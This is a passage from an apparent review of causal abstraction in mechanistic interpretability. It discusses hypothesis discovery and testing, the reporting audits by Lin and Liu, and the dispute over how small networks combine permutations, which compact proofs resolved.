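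An agent could also describe a circuit correctly without testing its description. Khan and colleagues gave the same material to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. On 31 circuits, it described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, but it carried out a causal intervention on only 15 of them.

Guessing from correlations worked less well on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and the other two partly. Gemini, which had the best task score on the small networks, got seven wrong, often because it treated a signal correlated with the answer as a cause. In every experiment, Khan and colleagues supplied the circuit in advance. And because HyVE outputs verbal descriptions, someone would still have to write the variables and rules to test the whole algorithm.

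### Learning the causal model from activations

Saulus and colleagues want to learn the high-level model directly from measurements of a system. They assume that low-level variables, such as neurons, influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. If six neurons all influence the same four later neurons, one factor between the two groups can account for all 24 connections. The factors then become the variables of the high-level model.

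They prove that if a system has this structure, the model over its factors is a causal abstraction of it. They also prove that the grouping is unique under what they call the anchor assumption. Without uniqueness, many sets of factors could fit the same system equally well, and the first result would be of little use. The assumption requires every factor to have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one that only that factor influences. The connections of these anchor neurons reveal the factor's own connections, so one can identify the groups from a table of which neurons influence which.

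This is the kind of uniqueness that the XOR networks lacked, but it depends on several conditions:

- The connections between neurons must really pass through a small number of factors, each with an anchor on both sides and at least two neurons feeding it.
- No unmeasured variable may influence several of the measured ones.
- Statistical independence between variables must reflect the causal graph and not a coincidence. This may be a poor fit for neural networks, where earlier activations fully determine later ones.
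- The researcher must know the number of factors.

Even then, the proof identifies a factor's values only up to a one-to-one recoding. If each factor is a weighted sum of its neurons, this recoding can only rescale and shift the values. The factors are unlabeled, so a person still has to interpret them.

In simulations with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in settings where the theory allows a correlation of 1. When Saulus and colleagues randomly mixed the factors in some of these settings, the correlations were still about 0.6 to 0.7, so the method did moderately better than a random mixture of the right factors.

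The experiments included only five neural networks, each with 96 hidden neurons and trained to recognize multiples of 6. GPT-2 small has 384 times as many neurons in its MLPs. A person would recognize multiples of 6 by checking whether a number is divisible by 2 and by 3. One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, divisibility by 6 (0.55) and by 3 (0.32) had weaker matches, but unrelated properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14.

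The researchers interpreted the factors by comparing them with properties they had thought of themselves. They acknowledge that a poor match could mean that the network uses some other strategy, which is when a discovery method would be most valuable. They also leave it to future work to test whether changing a learned factor changes the network's behaviour as predicted, so the evidence for an abstraction in these networks is still correlational.

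### What to try after a failed test

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that science normally separates discovery from testing. A clinical trial tests a drug that was discovered some other way, and this isn't considered a flaw in the trial. That is a fair reply, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that the difficulty of guessing multiplies the difficulty of testing, because every wrong guess requires another test. A failed test is much more useful if it narrows down the next guess.

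A single IIA score is a poor guide to revising a hypothesis. Dalton's failed search for a carry, for instance, left at least five explanations open. Causal scrubbing was more useful in Redwood's study of induction heads, where the researchers used the most damaging replacements to refine their hypothesis.

When a hypothesis fails, Li and colleagues look at which swaps still succeed. They link two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted outputs, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. In the logic task, the largest group consisted mostly of inputs for which "A and B" was false. On these inputs the answer is C, so a place in the network that holds C behaves as if it held the answer. This suggested splitting the answer into two variables, "A and B" and C. Repeating the procedure on "A and B" singled out A, so they recovered the structure of the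 formula step by step.

They had written the formula, though, so they could easily recognize what the inputs in a group had in common. In a network with an unknown algorithm, a group might be just as clear but much harder to interpret.

They also tested the method on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. The hypothesis was that it finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link, because the hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one but failed for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by plotting the score for each position. The new method found it automatically but gave no alternative hypothesis for the middle of the list.

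The groups can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues examined a subspace that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14%, but they found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities where it was around 98%. They described the subspace as highly faithful for those languages. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so a subspace with no influence would also score well.

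When a hypothesis fails on some inputs, Pîslar and colleagues combine it with others. Their combined model might, for example, add X and Y first on some inputs and Y and Z first on others. They assign the trivial model to inputs that no informative hypothesis explains well enough. They measure a hypothesis's strength by the share of inputs that do not need the trivial model, and its faithfulness by IIA. Researchers can then choose between a strong claim with more errors and a weaker one with fewer.

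On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single models covered about half the inputs or fewer at 100% IIA, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. Combining models could not reduce coverage, because the algorithm starts with the largest group of inputs that any one model can explain and then only adds to it. At an 80% threshold, combining made no difference because each model already covered every input.

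The algorithm also returns lists of inputs without a rule to explain why the network would treat one list differently from another. It scores swaps only between inputs on the same list. A combined model is therefore a good record of where each partial hypothesis works, but until someone finds the rule that separates the lists, it is a weak explanation of how the network switches between algorithms.

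### Refining a hypothesis on the data that tests it

When researchers revise a hypothesis to account for its failures, a later success on the same data is weaker evidence for it. Pîslar and colleagues grouped the inputs by which swaps succeeded, then reported the IIA of those groups. They had used every possible input (1,000 for addition and 64 for logic), so none remained for an independent test.

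Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Suppose a wrong hypothesis has a 10% chance of passing a test. If an agent proposes three wrong hypotheses and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 27%. HyVE allows up to three attempts and keeps the first hypothesis that passes, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would be if only one attempt were allowed.

Li and colleagues partly addressed this by training a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. For the list of ten statements, a simple rule based on position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features reached 98%. The groups were therefore not an accident of the original sample. But the new inputs came from the same templates, so the check could not reveal a mistake that depends on those templates.

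A stronger check is to freeze both the high-level model and the alignment, then test them on new kinds of input, as Wu and colleagues did when they applied Alpaca's learned rotation to a different price range. This partly justifies the effort of specifying a hypothesis in advance, because a frozen rule and rotation can't be reinterpreted to fit the results. Lindsey and colleagues got some of the same protection by fixing their labels before the perturbations, but how much depended on how specific the prediction was. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals, and several answers would have seemed reasonable, whereas "Sacramento" was the only answer that would have fit when they replaced Texas with California.

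## Which circuit claims researchers now accept

If causal abstraction has changed how researchers judge circuits, the literature should show it. Researchers might have withdrawn, narrowed or replaced a claim because it failed a formal test, or they might now run such tests routinely because reviewers expect them. Citations of causal abstraction are weaker evidence, since researchers can use its vocabulary and still test their circuits with ordinary ablations.

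### Audits of reporting practice

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checks whether interpretability papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result supports a causal claim. For example, a patching experiment supports a claim about a circuit only if the patch does not switch on a normally inactive pathway. With DAS, the search must find an alignment the network uses rather than an artefact of the optimization.

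In the first audit, one coder examined ten papers on circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four not at all. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two were mainly critiques of existing methods.

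The sample included two causal-abstraction papers, the Alpaca study and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Both discussed their assumptions only partially, and both partly used a score in place of an assumption. Although both had a formal definition of abstraction, neither spelled out why a high IIA should identify the mechanism. The two circuit-discovery papers did slightly worse, but four papers are too few for a comparison.

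Some of the codes seem harsh. The coder found no falsifiability test in the Alpaca study, although the study tested its learned rotation on new price ranges and ran the search on a random network, and either test could have exposed a spurious alignment. The IOI paper got the same code, although Wang and colleagues searched for failures of completeness and published the large ones they found. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the published circuit has 26.

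In the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They also found no section on identification assumptions, but an abstract would rarely mention one, so this result adds little. The coders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the type of causal claim, 0.52 for falsifiability, 0.43 for the use of a score in place of an assumption, and only 0.26 for how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions.

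Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they resolved these disagreements. The lower count includes all three causal-abstraction papers but only two of the seven papers on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on interpretability illusions had made researchers who use patching more careful.

The first audit is better evidence about what reviewers require. Eight of its ten papers appeared at conferences or workshops, so a missing section on assumptions did not prevent acceptance. But Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and warn that the sample cannot show how common the problem is. All ten papers date from 2023 or 2024, so they cannot show whether reviewers' expectations have changed since.

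Lin and Liu propose a rule, based on practice in econometrics, that authors state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. An informal circuit account could meet this rule, while a paper with an explicit causal model could break it, for example by reporting a high IIA without considering whether the optimizer had found a spurious alignment.

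### Borrowed definitions and ordinary tests

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and develop guidelines from them. The platform is only a proposal so far. They give an example of a checklist for auditing an activation patching study:

1. Define the behaviour and the hypotheses.
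2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant and that no test data has leaked.
4. Check that the corrupted prompts are realistic and change the behaviour.
5. Check that the metric fits the hypothesis.
6. Check that the patched parts match the causal claim.
7. Measure performance on clean and corrupted prompts before patching.
8. Reproduce some of the results.
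9. Repeat the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts.
10. Review the causal interpretation, look for redundant components, and record limitations.

An auditor could complete all ten steps with a hypothesis stated in words. Yet Lan and colleagues take their definitions for circuit discovery from causal abstraction. They define a hypothesis as a high-level causal model, and faithfulness as how closely that model matches the network under intervention. They suggest four criteria: the circuit preserves the behaviour, changes outside it have no effect, it contains nothing unnecessary, and the interpretation still holds when the data change. Researchers can check the first three without saying what any component computes.

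Their invented worked example also depends on an ordinary check. Researchers claim to have found the components that let a model recognize a possible heart attack from a patient's description. The auditors approve the prompts and reproduce the main results, but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors measure the logit difference instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one, so the claim fails.

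Mahale presents his study of IOI as an answer to this call. He proposes that a statement about a circuit is fit for regulatory documents only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses lead to it, and considers thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. The most common statement about IOI fell far short. When the choice was reduced to two vaguer statements, the more common one still reached only 73%. But because the rule measures agreement rather than accuracy, analysts could pass it by choosing very large circuits, which all led to the same statement.

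Other signs suggest that researchers cite causal abstraction more readily than they run its tests. Only one team entered the causal-variable track of the 2025 competition based on MIB. The causal-scrubbing test of the IOI circuit appeared in a comment under a blog post, and Lan and colleagues cite it as an example of a valuable result that readers of the paper could easily miss. The survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on causal verification, but causal abstraction appears in its table of contents only under a mathematical appendix. Headings are a crude measure, since the main text may still discuss the framework.

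### Two rival circuits for combining permutations

The main example in the call for audits is a dispute about small networks that combine permutations. A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. Five objects have 120 permutations. Each network receives two of them, x and y, and must identify xy, the result of applying y first and then x.

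The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y. It sets the sum to zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU, and uses the result to raise or lower the score of every possible answer z:

score(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

Here lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ come from the learned weights of neuron i, and c is a learned constant for each answer. Researchers can inspect every weight and try all 14,400 inputs, but two teams still reached different conclusions about how the network works.

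Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation ρ assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. In this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them using its ReLUs, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. The evidence included patterns in the weights, ablations, and a correlation between the network's scores and the algorithm's.

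Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets. One coset contains every permutation that moves object 1 to place 5. To check whether xy, which applies y and then x, is in this coset, a neuron can compare the place where y puts object 1 with the place from which x moves an object to place 5. The permutation xy is in the coset exactly when these two places are the same.

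In an example based on theirs, the neuron's number for x is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as k goes from 1 to 5, and its number for y is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as j goes from 1 to 5. If j and k are both 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron outputs zero. If j is 2 and k is 1, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2, and the neuron favours answers that do not move object 1 to place 5. If j is 2 and k is 3, the sum is −2, which ReLU sets to zero, so a second neuron with opposite signs must detect this mismatch. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify the permutation.

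Almost all the neurons in 228 trained networks showed a coset pattern. Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence for the matrix account also fitted cosets, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the simplest case. They then ran several interventions, using a method they describe as inspired by causal abstraction. These interventions exchanged weights, changed signs and added noise, but none was an interchange intervention on a stated variable.

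A third team showed that these interventions could not support the coset account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (not the team behind the Alpaca study), repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this task offers no cosets that such an algorithm could use. The results were nevertheless much the same:

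| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention also lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues took this as evidence for cosets because the matrix account did not predict it. But ReLU(s) equals half of s plus half of |s|, and in these networks the s term cancels out when the neurons are summed. Using the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the activations, which makes an already accurate network more confident whether or not it uses cosets.

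### How the third account settled the dispute

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at how the weights of different neurons fit together. In their main example, ρ gives each permutation of five objects a four-by-four matrix. These matrices only shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs (b, b′) of these vectors. Together, these neurons contribute

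score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

where the sum covers all the pairs and a is one fixed vector. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so bᵀρb′ is largest when b and b′ are the same. The ReLU term is zero for those pairs, so the largest values don't count against z. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some vectors onto others. Large values then occur for pairs whose ReLU term can be positive, which lowers the score of z.

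Both teams had therefore described the individual neurons correctly, but neither explained how the neurons work together. Each neuron's weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and are constant on each coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that these two observations combined are equivalent to their own observation about a neuron, although Lan and colleagues call the two studies incomparable.

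The new account also explained why networks in the first paper learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues converted them into compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computing than checking every input. The procedure has four steps:

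1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds every other score.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must be right on all of these.

A false explanation cannot produce a guarantee above the network's true accuracy. For all 100 networks trained on five objects, the guarantee from the coset explanation was 0%. The guarantee from the new explanation averaged 50.4%, with close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The new explanation took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

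Many of the failures were real gaps in the explanation. In some networks, the value of *a* varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks without these deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All the networks had the patterns described in the first two papers, so checking for those patterns would not have revealed which networks deviated.

A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because the proof must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Researchers also have to translate the verbal explanation into a program without a formal rule for doing so.

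This is the clearest case of a formal test affecting which circuit account researchers should believe, but the test was not causal abstraction. Interchange interventions might not have settled the matter, because both the coset account and the third account predict no change when a researcher swaps a neuron's number for x between permutations in the same coset. Explanations also do better under compact proofs when they save computation, so a complicated alignment map that did the network's computation itself would probably gain little. However, a compact proof has to account for every input, and the proofs here cover networks with a single hidden layer.

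### Claims kept, qualified or replaced

The table lists claims that researchers have re-examined, and what led them to change or question each one.

| Claim | What happened to it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 26 heads form the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Kept, with doubts about completeness | The original completeness test, comparisons of ablations, and causal scrubbing |
| The IOI circuit removes every repeated name | Narrowed to standard sentences | Sentences in which both names repeat |
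| A head in the parentheses network attends evenly to the right | Corrected | Causal scrubbing |
| Induction heads depend on one previous-token head | Expanded to several first-layer heads | Causal scrubbing |
| Networks combine permutations with matrices, or with cosets | Both absorbed into a third account | Closer study of the weights, and compact proofs |
| Small circuits in weight-sparse models explain those models | Qualified | The authors' own validation, and a replication using ablation |
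| A successful swap shows that a network normally uses a direction | Qualified, and still disputed | Counterexamples with dormant pathways |
| A high IIA shows which algorithm a network runs | Qualified | A proof, and tests on untrained networks |
| Sparse autoencoder features are a model's basic units | Weakened | Comparisons between autoencoders, and the MIB benchmark |

Leask and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Lin and Liu, inserted features from a larger sparse autoencoder into a smaller one trained on the same model. They found that about a third of these features captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed, and that features of the larger autoencoder could break down into combinations of features from the smaller one. Both results suggest that the choice of autoencoder affects which features seem basic.

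Causal scrubbing was the main cause of only two changes in which claims researchers accept. Both concerned small networks, and the method's developers ran the tests. In the IOI case, causal scrubbing added to doubts that ordinary ablations had already raised. Formal work also led researchers to qualify the claim about IIA, but that claim concerns what a formal test can show.

Despite these results, recent work still uses the published heads of the IOI circuit. This is reasonable because the tests cast more doubt on whether the circuit is complete and its stated algorithm is correct than on whether the heads matter.

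The record probably understates the influence of formal tests, because it omits hypotheses that researchers rejected before publication. The two models rejected in the Alpaca study, for example, never became published claims that a later paper had to correct. The record also omits circuits that nobody has re-tested, so it can't show what share of published claims would survive re-testing.

### What laboratories ask of an explanation

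Papers from large AI companies are some evidence of current standards, though they aren't official policies. OpenAI's researchers settled for mean ablation instead of full causal scrubbing for their weight-sparse circuits, and Anthropic's researchers relied mainly on perturbing labeled features. Both groups required interventions, but neither required an explicit high-level model.

Some projects don't require knowing the algorithm. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims for safety interventions and works with proxy tasks (measurable substitutes for the real problem). For example, a team that wants a more honest model may only need an intervention that works.

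Lan and colleagues argue that researchers need detailed standards even when a method works in practice, because they still have to define success and check that their benchmark represents the situations in which people will use the model. A steering method may work on one benchmark and fail on cases the benchmark leaves out. This is a good reason to test more broadly, but it doesn't require a causal model.
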